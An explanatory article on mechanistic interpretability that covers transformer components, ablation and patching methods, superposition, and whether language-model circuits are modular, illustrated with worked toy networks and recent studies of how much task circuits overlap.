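# Modular circuits in language models: the goal and the evidence

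## Circuits inside a language model and why they are hard to separate

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's computation, and nobody can understand that computation just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers compute. Much of it looks for circuits, which are sets of model parts and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour, such as closing a bracket or completing a name.

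Researchers would like circuits to be modular. Roughly, each circuit would do its job with its own parts, and a person could study it without first understanding the rest of the model. Instead, researchers have often found parts that serve many unrelated tasks.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. After any layer, the stream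 equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

Each layer adds two things to the residual stream. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. It then scores the current position and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the current query with that position's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, while values determine what information the head moves.

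The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, puts each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. Attention heads and whole MLP layers are the model's components, the coarse parts that its architecture defines.

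A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, which are set during training and then stay the same for every text. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular text. A large weight between two neurons contributes nothing on a text where the first neuron's activation is zero.

A model's components communicate with each other only through the residual stream, which they all share and which has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons using it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

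Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one token, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.511. Researchers who study circuits also need to compare two predicted distributions, often using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they multiply each token's probability in the first distribution by the logarithm of that probability divided by the token's probability in the second, then add up the results.

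Suppose the full model assigns probability 0.9 to a double closing quote and 0.1 to a single one, while a stripped-down version assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Now suppose the stripped-down version assigns 0.99 and 0.01 instead. If the double quote is correct, its loss falls to 0.01, which is better than the full model's, but the divergence is still about 0.14. A circuit can therefore be more accurate than the model at a task without being fully faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit describes the computation the whole model performs.

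### A circuit for closing a quotation mark

The word "circuit" comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are the things the network detects and whose edges are the weights between them. In current usage, a node can be almost any part of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows whole attention and MLP layers as nodes as well as much finer units, with edges for the information that flows between them. The choice of nodes affects whether two tasks appear to share a circuit, since tasks that use the same attention layer may use different numbers inside it.

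Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used very fine-grained nodes: single neurons, single entries of a head's queries, keys and values, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. They trained their models on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero, and these models have unusually small circuits. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it is small enough to describe in full.

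The circuit has two steps. At the position of the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP layer become active. One detects quotes and is positive for either kind. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the attention score is high only where there is an opening quote.

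For example, suppose the score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other positions. Softmax then gives the opening quote about 0.98 of the attention. If the value there is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head adds about +0.98 or −0.98 at the last position, and the sign determines which closing quote becomes more likely.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. But its two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which do something else. Gao and colleagues also found that some but not all of their circuits' nodes kept a single meaning across the full range of training text. Even in a model built to have few connections, a circuit's boundary depends on the task researchers start from.

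### Testing a circuit by taking parts away

A diagram like this is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model. The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing a part's contribution, running the model, and seeing what changes. The removed activation has to be replaced with something, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the options as zero, the average, random values, and activations from another input.

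Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, which is often not a neutral value. If a neuron's activation normally stays near 5, later layers have not been trained with a 0 there. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for ablation experiments, treats zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many texts, so it removes only what varies from text to text.

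When Gao and colleagues replaced the query of the head in the quote circuit with a constant, the loss over the whole training distribution rose by 0.000026 nats per token. When they set the query to zero, the loss rose by 0.000147, more than five times as much. A researcher with only the second figure might have concluded that the query carries information about the text, but a constant query works almost as well as the original.

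Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never normally takes. The quote-type neuron's values of +1 and −1 average to 0, which it may never take at a real quote. Gao and colleagues reply that putting a model into unusual states should hurt its performance far more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This argument seems right but limited. They also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which the model must still perform well when any part outside the circuit is set to any value it takes on other texts.

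Swapping in activations from a matched second prompt made the test easier to pass because, in a task about the type of a variable, it missed the parts that copy the variable's name. Both prompts in a pair used the same name, so the swap changed nothing in those parts.

Ablation can show that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour or that it is necessary. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything else, and necessary if the behaviour fails when one ablates only the circuit. If two heads can each copy the quote type unaided, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against changing a behaviour by intervening on some set of parts and then describing that set as *the* mechanism, when other pathways might produce the behaviour equally well.

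"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense, in which restoring part of a circuit is enough to bring back the behaviour, and that part can be much less than the full circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy circuit in which a head passes on the word "Nobel" and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Corrupting the word embeddings, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. But when the input is corrupted, restoring only the neuron's output brings the behaviour back, because the neuron is downstream of the rest.

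Gao and colleagues tested both sufficiency, in the stronger sense, and necessity. For sufficiency, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. For necessity, they ablated only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

A circuit can pass both tests without being separate from the others. Because both tests use texts from a single task, a circuit could pass them even if every one of its neurons also served a dozen other tasks.

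### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons do seem to work that way. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was responding to something cats and cars share, and it wasn't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic.

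The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of concepts into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important concepts when concepts were usually present. It stored four when each concept was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time, with their directions forming a pentagon.

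Three equally important concepts in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let A be "inside a double-quoted string", B "inside a nested list" and C "Korean text". The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.866)
C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of the stored vector with a concept's direction gives the reading for that concept. If only A is present, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The readings for B and C are interference, which means false signals for absent concepts. The interference does no harm here because a ReLU turns negative readings into zero. If A and B are both present, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.866) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B both come back at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and all three readings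 are zero.

Whether the triangle is better than dropping a concept depends on how rare the concepts are. Suppose each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Giving A and B a dimension each and dropping C produces an average squared error of 0.01. The triangle produces about 0.00015, because two concepts are seldom present at once. If each is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for dropping C. Most things a language model could usefully represent are rare in any given passage, so the hypothesis predicts a lot of overlap.

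Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition and can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept.

Bricken and colleagues give a simple case in which a neuron with two meanings produces a lower loss than a neuron with one, even though no directions overlap. The model has one neuron that is either on or off, and it sees four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that context's token but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Some researchers also argued in 2026 that individual neurons are cleaner than the superposition hypothesis implies.

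### What overlap does to circuits

Suppose a model stores concepts A, B and C as a triangle in two dimensions, and a researcher tests the circuit for closing quotes, which uses A, by setting the first dimension to zero. The reading for A drops from 1 to 0, which correctly shows that the dimension is necessary. But the readings for B and C also drop, from 1 to 0.75, which weakens the signals to the circuits for nested lists and Korean text. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because B and C overlap with A in any coordinates.

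Weights have the same problem, because a weight attached to the first dimension multiplies +1 when the text is inside a quoted string and −0.5 when it is inside a nested list. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that, more generally, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time.

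Two circuits may have a neuron in common for at least two reasons. The tasks may share a step, as closing a string and closing an f-string plausibly do, or unrelated computations may use the same neuron. An ablation that harms both tasks is consistent with either explanation.

Some researchers have responded by changing the units they study. For example, they train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates an MLP layer with more readable units. Others divide the weights differently, and still others change how they train the model so that it learns separate circuits.

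## What it means for a circuit to be modular

Because a circuit can pass ablation tests on one task without being separate from the rest of the model, researchers also look for modules. A module is a group of parts that does one job and depends little on everything else. In practice, people who call a network modular may mean any of four things:

- Structural modularity: connections are dense within groups of parts and sparse between groups.
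- Functional modularity: different jobs use different parts, and the same job uses the same parts wherever it occurs.
- Sparse use: few parts matter on any one input.
- Independence: one can remove the parts that an input does not need, in any combination, without harm.

A network can have some of these properties and lack others, and eight hidden units are enough to see how.

### A toy network and its connections

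The toy network has two tasks, and each input belongs to only one of them. In task A, the network receives +1 or −1 and should repeat it. In task B, it receives +1 or −1 through a different input line and should flip the sign. The loss is the squared error, so an output of 0 gives a loss of 1.

Units 1, 2, 5 and 6 form the first layer and read the input. Units 3, 4, 7 and 8 form the second layer, and the output is half their sum. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, with no nonlinear function. Units 1 and 2 each connect to 3 and 4, and units 5 and 6 each connect to 7 and 8, all with a weight of 0.45. Two weaker connections link these two groups, from 2 to 7 and from 6 to 3, each with a weight of 0.2.

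The usual measure of structural modularity comes from the study of social and biological networks. For a division into two groups, Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, defines it as

Q = (1/4m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) sᵢsⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of connections unit i has, and m is the total number of connections. The factor sᵢ is +1 if unit i is in one group and −1 if it is in the other. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of connections between i and j if connections were placed at random but every unit kept the same number of them. Q is therefore high when there are fewer connections between the groups than expected by chance. The comparison with chance is needed because simply minimizing the number of connections between groups would put every unit in a single group, which gives a Q of 0.

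Newman and Girvan's *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* gives a form that is easier to compute. Each group's contribution is the fraction of all connections that lie inside it, minus the square of the fraction of connection ends that belong to it, and Q is the sum of these contributions. In the toy network, each half contains 4 of the 10 connections and has half of the ends, so Q = (0.4 − 0.25) + (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5. The paper reports that real networks with community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, usually with more than two groups.

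Q depends on what counts as a connection. Adding the six missing connections between the halves, each with a weight of 0.001, would reduce Q to 0 while barely changing how the network behaves. Counting connections by their strength avoids this, as does the normalised cut, a related measure common in work on trained networks. Newman and Girvan warn that their algorithms always return some division, even for a random network, so a list of modules is not evidence of modularity until its score has been compared with chance.

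### Which parts do which job

The connections between hidden units do not determine what the halves do. In what we will call the separate network, task A's input goes to units 1 and 2 with a weight of 1, and task B's goes to units 5 and 6 with a weight of −1. On an input of +1 in task A, units 3 and 4 reach 0.9, unit 7 reaches 0.2, and the output is half of 2.0, which is correct. In the mixed network, both inputs go to all four first-layer units, with weights of 0.5 for task A and −0.5 for task B. This network also gets every answer right. It has the same connections between hidden units and therefore the same Q, but ablation gives very different results. The table shows how much setting units to zero raises the loss.

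| Units removed | Separate, task A | Separate, task B | Mixed, task A | Mixed, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 only | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 8 only | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the separate network, removing one half destroys performance on one task and barely affects the other, and removing the other half does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. In the mixed network, each half matters equally to both tasks.

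Researchers often summarise such results as circuit overlap. The usual formula, which *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) applies to the connections in two circuits, is intersection over union:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a task's circuit contains every unit whose removal alone raises the loss by more than 0.02. In the separate network, the circuits are units 1 to 4 and units 5 to 8, so their overlap is 0. In the mixed network, both circuits contain all eight units, so the overlap is 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 adds unit 7 to task A's circuit and unit 3 to task B's in the separate network, which raises its overlap to 2/8, or 0.25.

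Overlap also depends on the size of the circuits. Two circuits that each contain a random tenth of a model's parts have an expected overlap of about 0.05, while two that each contain a random half have an expected overlap of about 0.33. The choice of parts can also reverse the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 in the Gemma-2 models under one method of finding circuits. Circuits made of neurons overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, except for one pair of closely related tasks.

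Two circuits that share few connections may still have the same abilities, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* adds a second test. It runs the model on task A, keeps only task B's circuit intact, and replaces the value of every other connection with its value from a corrupted version of the input. If the model still does task A, then B's circuit can support both tasks, even if the two circuits share few connections.

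### Specialisation without reuse

Functional modularity has two parts, specialisation and reuse, which Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber tested separately in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). Specialisation means that a network uses different modules for very different functions. Reuse means that it uses the same module each time it performs an identical function.

They first trained a network and froze its weights. Then they trained a mask, which keeps or deletes each weight, to preserve performance on one task while keeping as few weights as possible. The surviving weights are the candidate module. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows whether the network can still perform other tasks without them.

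To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, which suggests some specialisation. The overlap is hard to interpret because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used, the intersection over union (IoU) would have been only 1/3.8, or 0.26. The researchers therefore also divided the intersection by the size of the smaller circuit, which would give 1 in that case.

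To test for reuse, researchers gave a network two pairs of numbers and asked for both sums. The networks learned addition twice, although a single adder could have computed both sums. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, deleting the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In a feedforward network, which has no such steps, accuracy after the deletion was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

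The same failure appeared in a series of image tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. Relearning the first layer would have been enough for each new task, but the network shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. When the researchers made a new mask start out favouring weights already in use, the later layers shared many weights, so reuse was possible, but the network didn't learn to do it without help. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult, because to reuse an adder, a network has to convert numbers from different places into the same format and send the answers to different places, all with ordinary weights.

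An explanation of one adder would not cover the other, so a researcher could find a clean, specialised circuit for a behaviour and still have explained only some of the places where the model does the same thing. However, these were small networks trained on narrow tasks, and the feedforward networks lacked the attention heads that a transformer can use to move information. The study also tested transformers on translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and they too had weights specific to certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules covered all of them.

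Studies of networks designed to be modular also show that a network's connections guarantee little about what its parts do. In the 2021 preprint of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman joined two small sub-networks and varied the number of connections between them. A network could have fairly high structural modularity and almost no specialisation. Specialisation appeared reliably only when the connections between the sub-networks were very sparse. In the published version (2025), they add that it emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise reports that forcing weights into clusters reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

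### Few parts at a time, and parts that can go

Sparse use means that few parts of a model matter on a single input, rather than on a whole task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces called parameter subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were used across the training text, but on average only 205, or 2.1%, mattered at any one token position. A sparsely used piece can still do several jobs. For example, a neuron that fires on one passage in a thousand is sparsely used even if those passages are a mixture of Korean text and academic citations.

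It is also unclear what it means for the other 98% not to matter. It could mean that the output stays the same when they are all removed together. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of the 98% is removed, fully or partly, and they train their decomposition against combinations chosen to change the output the most.

A third version of the toy network passes the double dissociation test but fails independence. It is the separate network with a constant of +1 added to unit 7 and −1 added to unit 8. The constants cancel in the output, so the network still gets every answer right. Removing units 5 to 8 still lowers performance on task A by only 0.01, and Q hasn't changed. But removing unit 7 alone now lowers performance on task A by 0.26 on average, and removing unit 8 alone lowers it by 0.25, although neither unit has anything to do with repeating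 a number. Removing both lowers it by 0.01.

Whether task A "uses" units 7 and 8 therefore depends on the test. If the test only requires that the unneeded units can be removed all at once, task A's circuit has four units and doesn't overlap with task B's. If they must be removable in any combination, task A's circuit has six units, and its overlap with units 5 to 8 is 2/8.

Bushnaq and colleagues use this point to doubt many circuits found with learned masks, because such a mask deletes everything outside the circuit in one particular way, and the circuit may depend on that method of deletion. The objection plausibly also applies to the masks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, although the inverted masks provide a second check that most such studies lack.

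### Why an explanation would want modules

The classic argument for modules comes from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. His *The architecture of complexity* (1962) describes a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room will even out in a few hours, while the rooms will take days to reach the same temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the remaining temperature changes.

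Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, define it by a matrix of the interactions between parts, whose entries are close to zero outside certain blocks along the diagonal. They show that one can treat the system as a set of independent subsystems plus a summary system with one variable for each subsystem. A language model has no exact counterpart to the hours and days, but a similar simplification is possible. If a module affects the rest of the model only through a signal that indicates the type of a quotation mark, a researcher studying the rest needs to know that signal but not how the module computes it.

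The saving grows with the size of the network. Among 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the neurons form 20 modules of 50, there are 24,500 pairs within modules and 190 pairs of modules, about a twentieth of the total. The saving is far larger when combinations have to be searched. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

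Sparse use also shortens the description of what the model does on a single input. Recording whether each of 9,972 subcomponents is in use takes 9,972 bits if all combinations are equally likely. If only 205 are in use, identifying them takes about 1,440 bits. Those bits only identify the subcomponents, and a reader would still need to know what each one does and how they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues note a similar limitation of their own method. They look for a short description of the weights in use, whereas the goal is a short description of the computation, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

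Modules should also help with prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. In the toy network with the cancelling constants, someone who had measured the effects of removing unit 7 and unit 8 separately might add them and predict a loss of 0.51 on task A when both are removed. The actual loss is 0.01. Independence rules out such errors among the parts an input doesn't need. It also lets explanations be combined. If one set of parts explains the first input and another set explains the second, a model containing both sets should still handle both inputs.

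Near-decomposability guarantees less when small interactions can have large effects. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers objects that the connections cutting across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. In an attention head, for example, if two positions have scores of 20 and 21, softmax gives the first about 27% of the attention. A stray signal that adds 2 to the first score, a 10% increase, raises its share to about 73%. The connections between modules must therefore have small effects as well as being weak, and only an intervention can establish that the effects are small.

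### Could anyone take apart a network without modules?

Bushnaq and colleagues make a stronger claim: "Without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units." By modularity they mean distinct parts doing different things on different inputs, which is close to sparse use. Read literally, the claim is too strong. The recurrent network that computed two sums computed both on every input, yet deleting the weights for one sum left the other intact. Its parts were separable because they affected different outputs.

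Short explanations don't always need modules either. For example, suppose a device computes whether an odd number of 1,000 switches are on. The effect of each switch depends on all the others, so no group of switches can be understood by itself, but one sentence describes the whole device because its rule is regular. Simon listed near-decomposability as only one of several kinds of redundancy that make complex systems easy to describe.

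A decomposition can have very sparse use and still be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate set of weights for every training example, each of which reproduces the network's output on that example and counts as unused on all others. Only one set would be in use at a time, but the result would be a lookup table that could be built without examining the network's internals. Independence excludes this case, because the sets for other examples would disturb the output if they were left in place.

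A weaker version of the claim still holds. We can study a network one part at a time only if there is some way to divide it into parts that interact weakly. Whether large language models can be divided this way is an empirical question. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that training favours modular solutions, all else equal, but acknowledges that real networks may have no modular solutions with a low loss. Simon also suggested that the world may look hierarchical because we fail to understand whatever is not hierarchical. Similarly, a method that can only return modules would make a network look modular even if it weren't.

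### Shared parts, spare copies and spread-out modules

Some parts should belong to every circuit. Almost any task on text depends on identifying the current word, so a module that does this would raise the overlap between all pairs of tasks, even though it does exactly one job. It would also lower Q. Adding a ninth unit connected to all eight units of the toy network would reduce Q from 0.30 to 0.14, even with the new unit in whichever group gives the higher Q. Simon found the same problem in economics, where consumption interacts strongly with most industries, and treated it as an exception to near-decomposability.

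The mixed toy network may even be a case of good reuse. Repeating a number and flipping its sign both require carrying a number to the output, and the network uses the same units for that step in both tasks. We can't tell from an overlap of 1 whether the tasks share a step like this or run unrelated computations in the same units. Csordás and colleagues largely avoided drawing conclusions from the amount of sharing because nobody knows how much is desirable. To tell whether sharing is reuse, a researcher has to find out what the shared units compute in each task.

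Spare copies cause the opposite error. If a step has two copies, neither is necessary, so a search for necessary parts will miss both, while a search for the smallest sufficient circuit will keep one arbitrarily. With ten steps and two copies of each, there are 1,024 equally small circuits for a single task. Two searches that each keep a random copy of every step will typically agree on five steps and differ on the other five, so their circuits share 5 of the 15 copies found between them, an overlap of 0.33. A researcher who didn't know about the copies could mistake the two results for circuits for different tasks.

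A module may also be spread over many neurons that it shares with other modules. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b, where a is the signal for task A and b is the signal for task B. Setting either neuron to zero damages both tasks. But half the sum of the two activations is a, and subtracting that amount from both neurons removes task A's signal and leaves task B's unchanged.

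In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such modules in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they scored how much removing one part of the activations harmed the first task while sparing the second, and how much removing another part did the reverse. In networks whose neurons used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, sorting individual neurons by task gave a score of 0.00, and searching for a better sorting gave only 0.08. Letting the method rotate the axes raised the score to 0.37, and letting it use more general linear combinations raised it to 0.47.

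Saha and colleagues also report that grammar and meaning occupy separable subspaces in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They checked whether sentences with the same grammar were neighbours in one subspace and sentences with the same meaning were neighbours in the other. This evidence is weaker because they did not test how removing either subspace changed the model's behaviour. Some invertible linear map can turn any two linearly independent readouts into separate coordinates, so a method that is free to choose the map may find a separation that the model does not use. They ran controls against this and limited how far the map could stretch the space, but they too name behavioural tests as the natural next step.

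## Whether different tasks use different components

If a model is functionally modular, different tasks should use different components. To test this on ordinary language models, researchers find a circuit for each of several tasks and compare the circuits. Most researchers treat attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components. These communicate through the residual stream, so a circuit can include an edge from any component to any later one.

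### How researchers find a task's circuit

The search starts with pairs of prompts. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give the example of subject–verb agreement. The clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", takes a plural verb such as "are", and the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", takes "is". The researchers also score how well the model does the task, in this case by subtracting the total probability of singular verbs from that of plural verbs. For some other tasks they subtract logits, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities.

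The next step is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the output of every component, then reruns the clean prompt but replaces the value one component sends along one edge with the value from the corrupted prompt. The model recomputes everything downstream, and the change in the score is the edge's effect. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the edge carried much of the information about whether the subject was plural.

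As in the earlier task about variable types, patching misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, such as a head that only detects that a verb comes next.

Testing edges one at a time is slow, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a million of them, according to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Most studies therefore use attribution patching, which estimates every effect from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when some value inside the model changes slightly. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

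effect(u→v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the score m with respect to v's input. Scoring all the edges takes only two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get gradients.

The estimate can fail badly where a later function has levelled off. Suppose u's output is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score equals u's output up to a maximum of 1. Patching u lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But a small change to an output of 3 doesn't change the score, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. With five points, at outputs of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient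 is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others. The average is 0.4, which gives an estimate of −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect.

The researchers then rank the edges by the size of their effects and keep the top ones. They ignore the sign, since an edge that works against the right answer is also part of the computation. Some studies keep a fixed share, such as 2.5% of all edges. Hanna and colleagues keep the smallest number of edges that gives a faithfulness of at least 0.85, with faithfulness defined as

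F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

The full model scores m on the clean prompts and m_∅ on the corrupted ones, with the clean prompt's answer counted as correct in both cases. To get m_C, the researchers run the clean prompts with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit. If m is 4, m_∅ is −3 and m_C is 3, then F is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the circuit passes. F can exceed 1 if the edges outside the circuit lower the full model's score. F is a narrower test than the KL divergence because it compares only the task score, not the whole predicted distribution.

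### How much the circuits overlap

Some neuroscientists believe the human brain processes language separately from reasoning and other kinds of thought, and Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in language models. Their five formal tasks, such as agreement and the plurals of invented words, test whether a model gets the form of language right. Their five functional tasks use language for something else, such as keeping track of objects in boxes or recalling capital cities. They found a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

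The median overlap between two tasks' edges, measured as intersection over union, was 0.11. It was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs, which is little evidence of a single network for formal language. The tasks still shared more edges than expected by chance, since two random circuits, each with 2% of the edges, would overlap by only about 0.01. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task, overlapped by 0.43.

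Differences in circuit size limit some of these overlap figures, as they did for addition and multiplication in the work of Csordás and colleagues. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of the edges on average and the circuit for recalling an object's colour 3.00%, so their overlap could not have exceeded about 0.24, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found nearly the opposite for whole components. It covers five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples.

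These circuits were consistent, covering a median of 88.6% of the components that mattered on a single example. But they weren't specific to their tasks. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave a similar gap of 1.6 points.

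MLP layers explain much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers. On a typical example, the top 10% were about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 layers chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. Removing almost every MLP layer would also ruin most tasks. However, the gap was about zero in Llama-3.2-3B too, where heads made up more than half of each task's circuit.

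Hanna and colleagues likewise found every MLP layer in every circuit. They conclude that this "MLP backbone" accounts for most of the overlap between tasks, but removing the shared network lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Two circuits can include the same MLP layer but use different edges into it, so counting edges should give lower overlaps than counting components. This difference in method can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap for most pairs of tasks when they counted components.

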